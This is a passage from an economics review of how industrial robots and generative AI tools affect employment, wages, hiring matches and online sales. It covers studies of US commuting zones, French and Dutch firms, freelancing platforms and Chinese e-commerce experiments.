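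They also followed individual workers, including those at firms without robots. Where competitors' adoption was one standard deviation higher, hourly wages at these firms rose by about 3% for everyone except blue-collar workers in routine jobs, whose wages seem to have fallen. Wages probably rose because firms with robots hire more engineers, technicians and office staff, so other employers have to pay more to keep theirs. Comparing these workers' wages at firms with and without robots would understate how much robots had raised them, because the firms without robots were paying more as well.

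## Robots: local job markets, whole countries and the dispute

The calculations for French, Spanish and Dutch manufacturing include jobs at robot buyers and their competitors, but not at a café that loses lunchtime customers when a factory cuts staff. Economists can capture such effects by comparing whole areas instead of firms. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) does this for the 722 commuting zones of the continental United States, which are local labour markets where most people both live and work. It compares changes in employment and wages from 1990 to 2007 between areas whose industries were adopting robots and areas whose industries were not.

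### Measuring an area's exposure

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts robots by country and industry but not by town. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worked out each area's exposure from its mix of industries:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the area's jobs) × (robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any, an area with 10% of its jobs in car plants would have an exposure of 2, and an area with 1% would have 0.2. In reality, the car industry has 38% of all robots and electronics has 15%. The exposure measure also excludes robots that an industry would have added simply by growing.

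If a union wins higher pay at US car plants, the carmakers may cut jobs and also buy robots. A study that used American robot purchases directly would then wrongly attribute both the higher pay and the job cuts to robots. To avoid this, the researchers predicted robot adoption in each American industry from adoption in the same industry in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, all of which were ahead of the United States. They also used each area's industry mix from 1970, before robots mattered.

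This design fails if something else affected the same industries on both continents. Chinese imports are the obvious candidate, but allowing for them hardly changed the results. Areas with high exposure after 1990 had also followed the same trends as other areas from 1970 to 1990. The American data are weaker because robot counts by industry begin only in 2004, so the researchers extrapolated three years of growth to fourteen. Filling the gap a different way gave almost the same result.

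For each extra robot per thousand workers, the share of people in work fell by 0.39 percentage points relative to other areas (with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 0.6), or about six jobs per robot. Hourly wages fell by 0.77%.

The researchers assume that each robot does the work of three people, but the estimated loss is six jobs. Most of the extra loss is outside the factories. In a related estimate, manufacturing accounts for 0.16 points of a 0.45-point fall in employment, and the rest comes from businesses such as builders, shops and personal services. People who lose factory jobs spend less nearby. A study of manufacturers would miss the losses in these other businesses even if it tracked every competitor.

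The job and wage losses also change over time. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the effect on employment was about 40% smaller and the effect on wages about 40% larger. They suggest that wages kept adjusting, which brought back some of the lost jobs.

### From local losses to a national figure

American firms added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007. Scaling the local estimate up to the whole country gives a loss of 756,000 jobs, but that figure leaves out any effects robots had on all areas alike. Cheaper cars help buyers in every state, and shareholders across the country receive profits from robots and spend some of the money where they live.

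The table shows why a comparison of areas cannot detect these effects. It compares two areas of equal size, one with no new robots and one with two per thousand workers, and applies the estimated loss of 0.39 points per robot. Each row assumes a different effect shared by both areas.

| Common effect on employment rate (points) | Area with no new robots | Area with two per thousand workers | Average |
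|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.88 | −0.49 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.78 | −0.39 |
| +0.19 | +0.19 | −0.59 | −0.20 |
| +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.28 | +0.11 |

The gap between the areas is 0.78 points in every row, but the average ranges from a clear loss to a small gain. Comparing areas therefore has the same missing intercept problem as comparing firms.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to estimate the effect common to all areas. In the model, areas trade with one another, robots in one area lower prices for buyers in the others, and households everywhere share the income from capital. Most of the model's numbers come from outside research, such as a cost saving of about 30% from using a robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo chose the other two, how strongly employment responds to wages and how easily the supply of robots expands, so that the model reproduced the local losses they had measured.

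In their model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot, a little over half the local loss. This result corresponds to the third row of the table.

The researchers got similar answers with other values for the main assumptions, but always within the same model, which has no central bank that might cut interest rates when jobs disappear and no new kinds of work for people to move into. They advise more caution with the national figures than with the local ones. The local loss is measured with a fairly narrow margin of error, whereas the national figure of 3.3 would change if the common effect were larger or smaller than the model implies.

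### Industries and areas in other countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries across 17 developed countries. Greater use of robots was associated with higher TFP, higher wages and lower output prices, according to *The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand*, a survey by Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022). Total employment did not change, but low-skilled workers' share of employment fell. The survey also covers a study of 14 European countries, which found that employment rose where robot use did.

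These results are compatible with large job losses at individual firms. An industry's total includes both the firms that lose customers and the firms that take them, so business stealing within the industry cancels out. But the total leaves out job losses at builders and shops, which made up most of the American loss. The fall in prices also matters, because it benefits buyers in a way that job counts don't measure.

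Dauth and co-authors (2021) compared local labour markets in Germany, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo did in the United States. According to the literature review in the Dutch study by Acemoglu and colleagues, robots also reduced factory employment and wages in Germany, but the job losses were smaller and hiring by other local employers offset them. In the United States, other local employers shrank as well. A robot can therefore eliminate several jobs in one country and cause no net loss in another, so the US estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot can't be applied worldwide.

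Humlum (2019) combined data on individual Danish firms with a model of the economy. Firms that adopted robots expanded, but production workers were worse off. Data from the adopting firms alone would show the growth but miss many of the losses, which fall on people who work elsewhere.

### The dispute over French factories

Two studies used much the same official French records and reached opposite conclusions. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, found that automation creates jobs, while Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, found that it destroys them.

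| | Aghion and colleagues | Bonfiglioli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1995–2017 | 1994–2013 |
| Technology | all industrial machines and tools on a firm's books | imported industrial robots |
| Why some firms automate more | their usual foreign suppliers got better | more of their staff do jobs a robot can do, in industries that use robots |
| Jobs at the firm | up 0.37% for each 1% more equipment | down in more exposed firms |
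| Jobs in the industry | up 0.93% for each 1% more automation | not studied |

Both teams worried that a growing firm hires people and buys machines at the same time. To address this, Aghion and colleagues looked at where each firm had bought its machines in the late 1990s. French firms tend to stay with the same supplier for years, so if German makers of car-plant machinery improve, French carmakers that already buy from them benefit more than those that buy elsewhere. The researchers identified which suppliers had improved by checking whose machines other European countries were buying more of.

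Bonfiglioli and colleagues found evidence for this worry. In the five years before French firms first imported robots, their sales and employment were already growing faster than other firms'. Afterwards, their lead in employment growth faded. To isolate the effect of robots, the researchers used the share of each firm's workers who did replaceable jobs, such as welding or assembly, in 1994. Employment growth at firms with many such workers fell behind that at firms with few, especially in industries that already used robots. The gap was 0.36 percentage points a year wider in a robot-rich industry than in a robot-poor one. Output per worker rose faster at the exposed firms.

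Bonfiglioli and colleagues think the results differ because ordinary machinery helps workers, whereas robots replace them. When they widened their measure to include all machines for lifting, handling, loading and welding, the effect on jobs halved and was no longer distinguishable from zero. That fits their explanation but supports it only weakly, because both estimates are so imprecise that they may not differ. The job losses also disappeared when they measured robots with American industry data, which they attribute to the broad categories in those data.

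Another of their results raises doubts about their measure, because exposed firms that never imported a robot lost jobs at the same rate as the whole sample. Some of these firms may have bought robots from French dealers, and customs records would miss those purchases. But the measure may also reflect something other than a firm's own robots, such as a wider decline in the kind of work its staff did.

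Aghion and colleagues gave their best answer in a 2022 draft, before the 2023 version of the rival study. They argue that if machines simply helped workers, employment would have risen in every industry and workers would have received a larger share of value added. Neither happened. Their causal test also relied on shifts in the supply of automation equipment, including robots, automatic welders and computer-controlled machine tools. Shifts in the supply of other capital goods did not predict which French firms invested.

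This answers the objection that they measured the effect of forklifts and furnaces, but it does not show that robots alone create jobs. Aghion and colleagues cite an estimate that robots make up less than 0.3% of spending on equipment, so the average effect of automation equipment on jobs could easily be positive even if the effect of robots is negative. Both teams may be right about the technology they measured.

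### Jobs taken from abroad

For an economy-wide estimate, the most important finding by Aghion and colleagues is that whole industries added jobs only if they faced a lot of foreign competition, while firms that invested added jobs either way. In industries with little foreign competition, the firms that invested gained largely at the expense of other French firms, and the industry as a whole did not grow. Where there was a lot of it, they took customers from foreign firms, whose losses do not appear in French data.

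Adopters could win those customers because they charged less. Export prices fell by about 10% in the four years after a firm made an unusually large investment. The lower prices benefit buyers in every country, but some of the extra French jobs would otherwise have gone to Italian or German factories. A study of all Europe might find no gain in employment. Studying a whole industry instead of single firms does not remove the effect of business stealing if the industry sells across borders.

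Their survey concludes that if one country taxes robots to protect its factory workers, it may lose orders to countries that don't, and the workers may lose their jobs anyway. Aghion and colleagues also suggest that trade explains why the effects of robots look worse in the United States, where firms sell mostly to a huge home market and so take customers mainly from one another. In Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital*, French areas that invested more in machinery gained jobs and higher wages, the reverse of the American pattern.

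That still leaves the estimate of a 3.2% loss of French manufacturing jobs from robot buyers and their competitors, which covers a shorter period and only robots. Anyone applying the French evidence to another technology has to decide whether that technology is more like a robot or a machine tool.

### Who gains and loses inside a firm

The December 2025 version of the Dutch study by Acemoglu and colleagues shows that a firm's job count can hide a drop in hours for its existing workers. Firms that adopted robots produced about 15% more than comparable firms and their total hours rose, but the people who already worked there put in 1 to 2% fewer hours. The increase in total hours came from new hires.

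After a firm adopted robots, hourly pay fell by about 5% for blue-collar workers in routine jobs and rose by 3.5% for everyone else, compared with similar workers at other firms. When the researchers follow the same people over time, the gain shrinks to 1.5%, and the loss is under 1% and could be zero. There is still a clear gap of about 2% between the two groups within the same firm.

The estimates shrink because firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots don't do, and a plain comparison counts some of that advantage as an effect of the robots. Dutch law makes dismissal difficult, so a similar firm in the United States might have cut jobs where Dutch firms cut hours.

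The study is good evidence on who loses when firms adopt robots, but it is based on only 218 adopting firms. The researchers counted a firm as an adopter once its robot imports passed about €2,500, far less than a typical robot costs, so a few of these firms may have bought only parts.

### From robots to AI software

Business stealing, effects on local shops and gains common to all areas are not specific to robots, so AI studies face the same difficulties. The effects of AI may differ from those of robots in size and even in sign, for four reasons.

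A robot costs roughly $44,000 to $88,000, and the specialists who install and program it account for about two thirds of the total bill. In the model Acemoglu and Restrepo used, these specialists are scarce, so they keep much of the saving from automation as higher fees and less of it reaches customers. A software licence needs far less installation, so more of the saving should reach customers as lower prices, which raises demand and employment.

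A low price can also reduce employment, because a firm will buy a cheap tool even if it is only slightly better than a person. Economists call such tools "so-so technologies". They are productive enough to replace workers but not enough to create much demand elsewhere. An example would be a chatbot that handles complaints about as well as the staff it replaced, at slightly lower cost.

AI is spreading faster than robots did. The United States took 14 years to add one robot per thousand workers, while the European Central Bank's survey found that more than half of workers already use AI on the job, only a few years after ChatGPT appeared. Workers and towns will have less time to adjust. Researchers will also find it harder to compare areas, because car plants cluster in a few places and office work is everywhere. If every area has plenty of exposed jobs, more of AI's effect will be common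 to all of them, and a study that compares areas, like the American one, will miss more of it. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that even for robots, the response of jobs and wages may change once the machines are widespread.

An industry that automates and cuts its prices keeps its workers only if customers buy much more. The standard example of this happening is cash machines, which took over part of the bank teller's job but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found that exposure to robots raised sales more where customers switch easily between products, but the estimate of the matching difference in jobs was too imprecise to be sure of.

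For AI, the answer will vary by product. The app stores had many more new apps but no more total use, which suggests that demand for phone apps was already nearly met. Companies may have much more unmet demand for software they write for their own use. Software is also easier to export than cars, so a country whose firms adopt AI early could gain jobs at other countries' expense, as French factories seem to have done.

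Robots took over the work of machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials, and the American wage losses were mainly among low- and middle-paid workers. In the Netherlands, pay rose for workers outside routine blue-collar jobs, even at firms without robots, probably because demand for them grew across the industry. These workers include office staff, and many AI tools are aimed at office work. The people who gained from robots may therefore have to compete with AI, and it is not obvious who would gain instead.

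Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested whether other technologies reduced employment and wages as robots did, and found that investment in computers and other information technology did not. AI's effects could resemble those of either technology, depending on how firms use it. Alibaba's first assistant suggested replies to a human agent, much as office software helps a clerk. The company's later system answered the customer itself and called in a person when it failed, which is closer to a robot on an assembly line.

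## AI-written job posts and cover letters

Employers post short remote jobs on online hiring platforms, and freelancers apply with a written pitch and a price. The platform logs every post, application and hire, so economists don't have to piece the market together from tax and customs records, as they did for the market around each robot buyer. They can use the logs to check whether an AI tool saves its user time and also whether employers fill more jobs.

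### Drafts for employers

*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports a trial in which a platform offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing it, but they made no more hires than employers who weren't offered a draft.

An earlier version, Wiles and Horton's *More, but Worse* (2024), describes the trial in more detail, with slightly different estimates. The trial ran in June and July 2023 and covered 181,962 employers who were about to write their first post on the site. Employers who got the offer could describe the job in a sentence or two and have a language model write the rest. Three quarters accepted, and most barely changed the draft. Average writing time fell from 8.1 minutes to 4.5.

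| Per 1,000 new employers | No AI draft offered | AI draft offered |
|---|---|---|
| Posted a job | 248 | 304 |
| Applications received | 4,051 | 5,233 |
| Hired someone | 48 | 48 |
| Applications per hiring employer | 84 | 109 |

The share of posts that led to a hire fell from 19.2% to 15.7%. If the 56 extra employers hired nobody and the other 248 hired as usual, the share would be 15.8%, almost the same as the actual figure. So the tool attracting employers who were not serious about hiring could explain the whole drop. Wiles told MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* that some of them only wanted to see who was available. Employers offered the tool also started conversations with about 16% fewer applicants per post.

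Wiles and Horton think the drafts also made the posts less useful. The median post grew from 56 words to 88, but posts became more alike. In an example from MIT Sloan, an employer needs a programmer with four years' experience in two particular languages, but the AI draft asks for an experienced go-getter with a background in software. Vague posts may have prevented some hires. If so, some of the 56 extra employers must have hired, because the hiring totals are equal. We cannot tell from the trial how much each explanation matters, since nobody knows which of the 304 employers would have posted without the tool.

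Job seekers also lost a way to tell which employers were serious about hiring. Without AI, employers who spent longer on a post usually wrote more and attracted more applicants, who took the length and detail as a sign of serious intent. The AI drafts were all about the same length, and the posts that took employers the least time drew more applicants.

Wiles and Horton put the resulting loss, mostly job seekers' wasted time, at six times the employers' time saving per post. Figures in the 2024 version show how the ratio could be that high. Posts by employers with the offer received 106,565 more applications, or about 3.9 for each of their roughly 27,600 posts. Employers saved 3.6 minutes per post. If an application takes one minute to write, the extra applications take more time than the employers saved. If it takes five and a half minutes, they take six times as much.

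That sum is only a rough illustration. It values everyone's minutes equally and counts every extra application as additional work. Some freelancers may have answered an AI-drafted post instead of another one. In that case they wasted less time than the sum implies, but employers in the comparison group lost applicants. The platform chose employers at random within a single market, so this trial also has the problem of an affected comparison group.

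The effect on posting may also be specific to newcomers. Only 25% of first-time employers who start writing a post publish it, compared with 92% of those who have posted before, so AI drafts have little room to increase posting among experienced employers. The researchers counted hires for two weeks after each post, so they would miss a newcomer who hired nobody at first but returned a few months later with a real job.

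Wiles suggests charging employers ten cents or a dollar to use the tool, which might deter those who have no real job to offer. But the fee would also reduce the tool's only benefit to employers, which was to make posting a job easier.

### Letters for job seekers

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com, one of the largest freelancing platforms, added a button that writes a cover letter for the job on the screen. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans had access to it, and employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) covers 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after it. The average job attracted about 51 bids.

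The researchers measured how closely each cover letter matched the job post by the distinctive words they shared. Before the AI cover-letter tool launched, a letter that matched one standard deviation better than another for the same job had a 17% higher chance of winning it. Access to the tool raised the average match by 19%, even though workers with access used it for fewer than one bid in five.

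Cui and colleagues then used difference-in-differences to see whether access also helped workers get a callback, which on this platform is a private message from the employer. The chance of a callback rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2%, relative to workers without access.

This estimate is fragile. Before the launch, workers with access sent about 19 bids in an active week, compared with 2 for the others. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month earlier, and anyone could use it to write letters. Without an adjustment for GPT-4, the estimate is twice as large. Even with the adjustment, Cui and colleagues found that the result does not hold if the two groups' trends would have differed even slightly without the tool, and they call it suggestive.

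Even an exact 5.2% would not measure how much the tool helped a worker who had it. Workers with access sent 85% of all bids. Suppose employers make a fixed number of callbacks, so that every extra one for a worker with the tool is one fewer for a worker without it. A gap of 0.38 points would then combine a gain of 0.06 points for workers with the tool and a loss of 0.32 points for workers without it, so most of the measured benefit would be that loss.

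Cui and colleagues address this problem in an appendix. Their estimate combines the effect of having access in the post-launch market with any difference in how much the changed market affected the two groups. They argue that this difference is probably small because both groups had written similarly well-matched letters and had similar success before the launch. The estimate is therefore a fair measure of *b*, the effect of a worker's own access, but it does not measure *c*.

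### What employers did instead

After the tool launched on the platform, the link between a well-matched letter and a callback became 52% weaker, and the link with a job offer disappeared. The tool had helped the weakest writers most, as in the office-writing trials, so a good letter no longer distinguished one applicant from another.

Workers who never used the tool lost out too. For letters written without it (some of which may have come from ChatGPT), the link between how well a letter matched the job post and callbacks fell by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Employers could not reliably tell the two apart, so they discounted both. A comparison of workers with and without access would largely miss this harmful spillover.

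Employers shifted their trust from cover letters to the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, and the link between that score and callbacks grew 22% stronger. Employers with hiring experience on the site adjusted more than new ones. This shift favours established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews and could once make up for that with a careful letter.

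Across the market, the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project stayed about level, and so did bids and winning prices. Cui and colleagues consider this preliminary, because the first months after the launch may not show the tool's long-term effect. The charts also follow one market over time, without a comparison market that lacked the tool. Freelancer.com also limits how many bids a worker can send each month, from 6 on the free plan to 100 on the cheapest plan that includes the tool. Where applying is unlimited, AI could overwhelm employers with applications.

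### When writing costs nothing

Employers could hire the same number of people but choose worse workers. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this possibility with a model of coding jobs on the same platform.

The model builds on the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, in which an action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. Employers cannot see a worker's ability or cost of doing the job. Each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into a written proposal. Able workers find it easier to tailor a proposal to the job, so they put in more effort and send better ones. Employers learn to treat a good proposal as evidence of ability and weigh it against the price.

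Galdin and Silbert fitted this model to data from before language models were widely used. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. The correlation between proposal quality and the worker's estimated ability was 0.55. Visible facts such as reputation on the platform explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

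They then simulated the same market with proposals that take no effort to write. In this version employers learn nothing from a proposal, so they judge ability from the other facts they can see, and workers compete on price alone.

| Simulated effect of costless writing | Change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
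| Hires per job posted | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Surplus here is what each side gains from a hire after subtracting its costs. Able workers lose partly because they tend to have higher costs, such as better-paid work they would have to give up, so they cannot compete on price. Employers hire less able workers but pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel. Workers as a group lose less than the fall in their wages suggests, because they no longer spend time writing proposals.

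The simulation deliberately leaves out AI's other possible effects, such as helping a programmer finish the job faster. It also removes the signal completely, whereas only 17% of bids on the real platform used the built-in tool after its launch. That may be why Cui and colleagues saw no fall in wages. A 1.5% drop in hires per job would also be hard to spot in a chart of weekly totals.

The two studies disagree more about reputation scores. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers made up for less informative letters by relying on work history. If Galdin and Silbert are right that reputation is a weak indicator of ability, work history is a poor substitute, and employers made worse hires even though the number of hires did not change. The share of jobs completed did not fall, which is some evidence against this, but completion rates don't distinguish a mediocre programmer's work from a very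 good one's.

A similar pattern appears outside freelancing. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 Dutch university students write cover letters to four large companies, some with ChatGPT and some without. Recruiters who did not know which letters were written with ChatGPT gave those letters higher marks but were no more likely to want to interview the applicants. ChatGPT had mostly improved the introductions and conclusions, while the recruiters cared about motivation and clarity. Using a model based on these results, the researchers estimate that AI-written letters make matching up to 0.8% less efficient, close to Galdin and Silbert's 1%. The two figures come from different models and different kinds of job, so their agreement is only weak support for either estimate.

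### Better résumés and the people they displace

A trial of help with résumés had a much more positive result. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), a large online platform gave half of its 480,948 new job seekers a writing aid in the summer of 2021. The aid underlined errors and suggested corrections but, unlike ChatGPT, did not write text itself. Among job seekers who completed a profile and were approved by the platform, employers hired 3.34% of those with the aid within a month and 3.09% of those without it, a relative difference of 8%.

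Employers paid workers who had used the writing aid about 10% more per hour and were just as satisfied with them as with other hires. Wiles and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped employers see what an applicant could do. If good writing had mainly been a sign of ability, the aid would have misled employers and their ratings should have dropped. Their conclusion may not hold for writing jobs, where the ratings are too imprecise to test it.

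Wiles and colleagues write that the trial "cannot speak to crowd-out effects", meaning whether these hires came at other people's expense. They expect such effects to be small because newcomers compete with many established workers. But having many competitors spreads the losses across more people without reducing the total.

The aid led to about 240 more people with jobs among the roughly 97,000 who had it. What that means for the platform depends on where the jobs came from:

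- If all of them would otherwise have gone to newcomers without the aid, the aid got 120 extra people hired and cost 120 others a job. Its true effect on users was about 4%, and total hiring did not change.
- If they would have gone to established workers, 8% is the right figure for the newcomers, but total hiring still did not change. Wiles and colleagues think this might even be welcome, since a first job on the platform is the hardest to get.
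- If employers would otherwise have hired nobody, all 240 are a gain for the whole market.

Clearer résumés could plausibly lead to hires for some job posts that would otherwise go unfilled. In the trial of AI-drafted posts, four out of five posts led to no hire even without the tool. The résumé trial does not show how often clearer résumés had this effect.

### Randomising whole markets

To measure displacement, researchers need to randomize twice, as in the trial of bank loans in a Chinese city. They first randomly choose what share of people in each market will get help, and then which people will get it.

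Researchers can compare people without AI writing help in two markets, one where many others have it and one where nobody does. Any difference in their outcomes is displacement or some other spillover.

Suppose 20% of job seekers find work in markets where no one gets AI writing help. In markets where half of job seekers get it, 24% of those with help find work and 16% of those without. An ordinary trial inside one of these mixed markets would estimate that help raises the chance of finding a job by 8 points. Comparing them with the markets without help shows that it raised the chance by 4 points for those who got it, lowered it by 4 points for the rest, and created no jobs.

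Crépon and co-authors (2013) ran a trial of this kind in France, offering young, educated unemployed people help with finding work. They randomly set the share of eligible people offered help in each of 235 local job markets at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. After eight months, people who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than eligible people who had not. The advantage later faded, and it had come partly at the expense of people without help, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme produced very little net benefit.

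An online platform has no separate local job markets to compare, but it could vary the share of workers with an AI writing tool by type of job. For example, it could give the tool to nobody in translation, half of the workers in graphic design and everyone in web programming. With enough categories, researchers could separate the tool's effect on the market from the effect of GPT-4, which reached all the categories at once. Some workers would apply in several categories, which would make the results less clear.

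Cover letters are an extreme case, because only one applicant usually gets the job. If the employer was going to hire somebody anyway, one applicant's better letter cannot raise the number of hires, and *c* cancels *b* exactly. But the number of jobs in a country is not fixed, since employers who can hire more easily may open more positions. Many uses of AI also have little to do with winning a contest. For example, an online shop that answers a visitor's question well may sell something to a person who would otherwise have bought nothing.

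## AI tools for online shops

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers a visitor's question and the visitor buys a kettle. The shop records the sale, but not what the visitor would have done without the chatbot. The visitor might have bought no kettle, bought one from another shop, or come back for the same one a week later. The country's total kettle sales rise only in the first case. Two teams of economists have used the records of whole online platforms to try to find out what such visitors would have done.

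### Seven experiments on shoppers

*Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run with a platform where hundreds of thousands of mostly small sellers reach buyers in more than 100 countries. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven parts of its business. In six of them, it randomly assigned shoppers to either the AI version or the old one. For adverts on Google, it randomly selected products instead. One of the five researchers works for the platform, and two others were its consultants during the project.

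| Part of the business | What the comparison group got | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before buying | automatic message that no help was available | sales +16.3% |
| Search in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | basic translation of the search words | sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | existing description, if there was one | sales +2.1% |
| Marketing messages to phones | about 2,000 different messages, written by staff | sales +1.6% (could be zero) |
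| Titles of adverts on Google | seller's own title | sales −4.5% (could be zero) |
| Disputed card payments | replies by sellers or a few outsourced workers | success rate +15% |
| Live chat with support staff | chat in English without translation | customer satisfaction +5.2% |

The chatbot's effect is large partly because the comparison group got no help. In further tests, the chatbot alone did about as well as human staff. Shoppers who had the chatbot, with a human to take over when needed, spent 11.5% more than shoppers who dealt only with humans, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. The effect of AI-written descriptions also depended on the existing description. On English-language pages, they raised sales by 6.5% for products whose descriptions had been under 50 words and made no clear difference for other products.

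### Why the researchers called it productivity

In the February 2026 version of their study, Fang and colleagues treated the extra sales as a rise in TFP. They used a standard equation for a firm's output, in which *A* is TFP and α is the weight on capital:

output = *A* × capital^α × labour^(1−α)

For small changes, this becomes:

growth in output = growth in *A* + α × growth in capital + (1−α) × growth in labour

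The platform used almost the same staff and equipment for both groups, so the last two terms are close to zero and any growth in output must be growth in *A*. Both groups also faced the same prices, so higher sales meant more goods sold, which avoids the usual problem with revenue TFP.

This reasoning works for the platform but not for its suppliers. To sell 3% more kettles, the platform has to buy 3% more, and factories and couriers need more steel, fuel and working hours to make and deliver them. If the platform buys goods for $80 and sells them for $100, an extra $5 of sales adds $1 to its own value added. The other $4 goes to suppliers, who also used more inputs, so they may not have become more productive even though the platform has.

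Fang and colleagues estimate that the four tools with positive effects on sales add $4.63 to $5.18 of sales per shopper per year, with search accounting for more than half. They scale each effect up to a year to get this figure. The true average is probably lower. The calculation assumes that a typical shopper asks a pre-purchase question about once every two months, but the chatbot experiment included only people who had asked one. It also applies the search result to all shoppers, although the search experiment covered only speakers of three languages that the platform had previously served poorly.

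### Where the extra purchases came from

Choosing shoppers at random removes one kind of business stealing. The search experiment recorded everything each shopper bought on the platform, so if better search results led someone to buy from seller A instead of seller B, that person's total spending did not change and the switch did not count as a gain. The experiment on product descriptions tracked only the roughly 45,000 products in the test, so some of its 2.1% gain could have been sales taken from other products on the same platform.

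In February, Fang and colleagues concluded that the gains reflected market expansion. More shoppers made a purchase, while average spending per buyer did not change. But a shopper who buys on this platform instead of a competing one also counts as an additional buyer. The gains were concentrated among people who had bought little on the platform in the previous 30 days. Fang and colleagues see these people as inexperienced shoppers who need more help, but some may be experienced shoppers who usually buy elsewhere, and their extra spending would then come from competitors.

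The latest version, from June 2026, has the more modest title *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* and describes the results as short-run improvements in sales. Its stated limits include possible shifts in purchases over time or between categories, and the lack of any response from competitors. Fang and colleagues now write that they cannot attribute the gains to market expansion.

Timing is a serious concern because most of the experiments were short. The analysis of phone messages covers one day, the tests of product descriptions lasted a week each, and the search tests lasted nine days. A message that persuades someone to buy on Tuesday instead of Friday looks like an extra sale in one day's data. Multiplying that day's gain by 365, as the annual estimate does, would count the same shifted purchase repeatedly.

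Caixin Global (2025) reported that competing Chinese platforms were rolling out AI tools while consumer spending was weak. Alibaba used AI to distribute 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in coupons during its autumn sales festival, and a 15% larger share of shoppers made a purchase than with its earlier methods. If several platforms use such tools on the same households, each can measure a gain in its own experiments while their combined sales hardly change.

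### An AI system for every seller

Barwick and colleagues studied sellers on a large Chinese platform, which built an AI system into the software that sellers use to run their shops. From April 2024 the system could write listings and edit product images and videos. From July it could also suggest products and suppliers, compare a shop with its competitors and help with customer service. Sellers got the first month free and then paid 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

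The platform records which sellers used the system, when, and for what. Barwick and colleagues matched adopters with similar non-adopters and compared how their sales changed between October 2023 and July 2025. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, nearly all of it from a 47.0% rise in the number of orders. The smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains.

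A 52% gain is very large for a tool that costs $14 a month. A shop selling 50,000 yuan of goods a month would sell about 26,000 yuan more, and even a 5% profit on that would pay the fee 13 times over. Sellers chose whether to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they were about to launch new products or had decided to expand. Matching shops on past sales does not account for these plans.

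Barwick and colleagues checked for selection with an instrumental variable, something that makes sellers more likely to adopt AI but doesn't otherwise affect their sales. The results were similar. If the instrument meets that condition, it deals with selection, but it can't separate new sales from sales taken from other sellers, because an adopter's sales rise in either case.

Suppose adopters start with 5% of the sales in a category. If all their extra orders are new, the category grows by about 2.6%. If they take all the extra orders from other sellers, the category does not grow, adopters gain about 48% and the others lose about 2.5%. In both cases, adopters' sales rise by 51.6% relative to other sellers' sales.

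The measured saving in staff time may be overstated for a similar reason. Adopters spent less staff time per order, but that can happen even if AI does none of the work. A shop whose one employee works eight hours a day and handles 40 orders spends 12 minutes on each. If the shop gets 47% more orders and the employee's hours don't change, the figure falls to about 8 minutes. If those orders came from another shop, staff time per order rises there. Some of the saving is probably real, because AI does write listings that people used to write.

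### Did the market grow?

To find out whether adopters had only taken customers from others, Barwick and colleagues looked at whole product categories. They expected AI to help most in categories where demand had been hard to predict and buyers and products had been poorly matched before the AI system arrived. They found that existing firms in these categories sold more, and that more new sellers and products appeared. They conclude that AI expands markets "rather than merely shifting sales from non-adopters to adopters".

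This is better evidence than the 51.6% figure. If AI had only moved customers between sellers of similar products, gains and losses would have cancelled out within each category. The growth in existing firms' sales suggests that the newcomers did not just take their customers. In the app stores, by contrast, new apps multiplied but total use did not. The test groups categories by a problem they already had, so it does not depend on which sellers chose to adopt AI. It measures the combined result for adopters and their competitors, whereas the French study of robots measured the share of each firm's market held by competitors with robots.

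The test could still mislead if sales in the categories were already growing at different rates. Demand is hard to predict where fashions change quickly, and sales in such categories might have grown faster in 2024 and 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing the categories' growth before the launch would help, but it could not rule out the effect of a new fashion that began around the same time.

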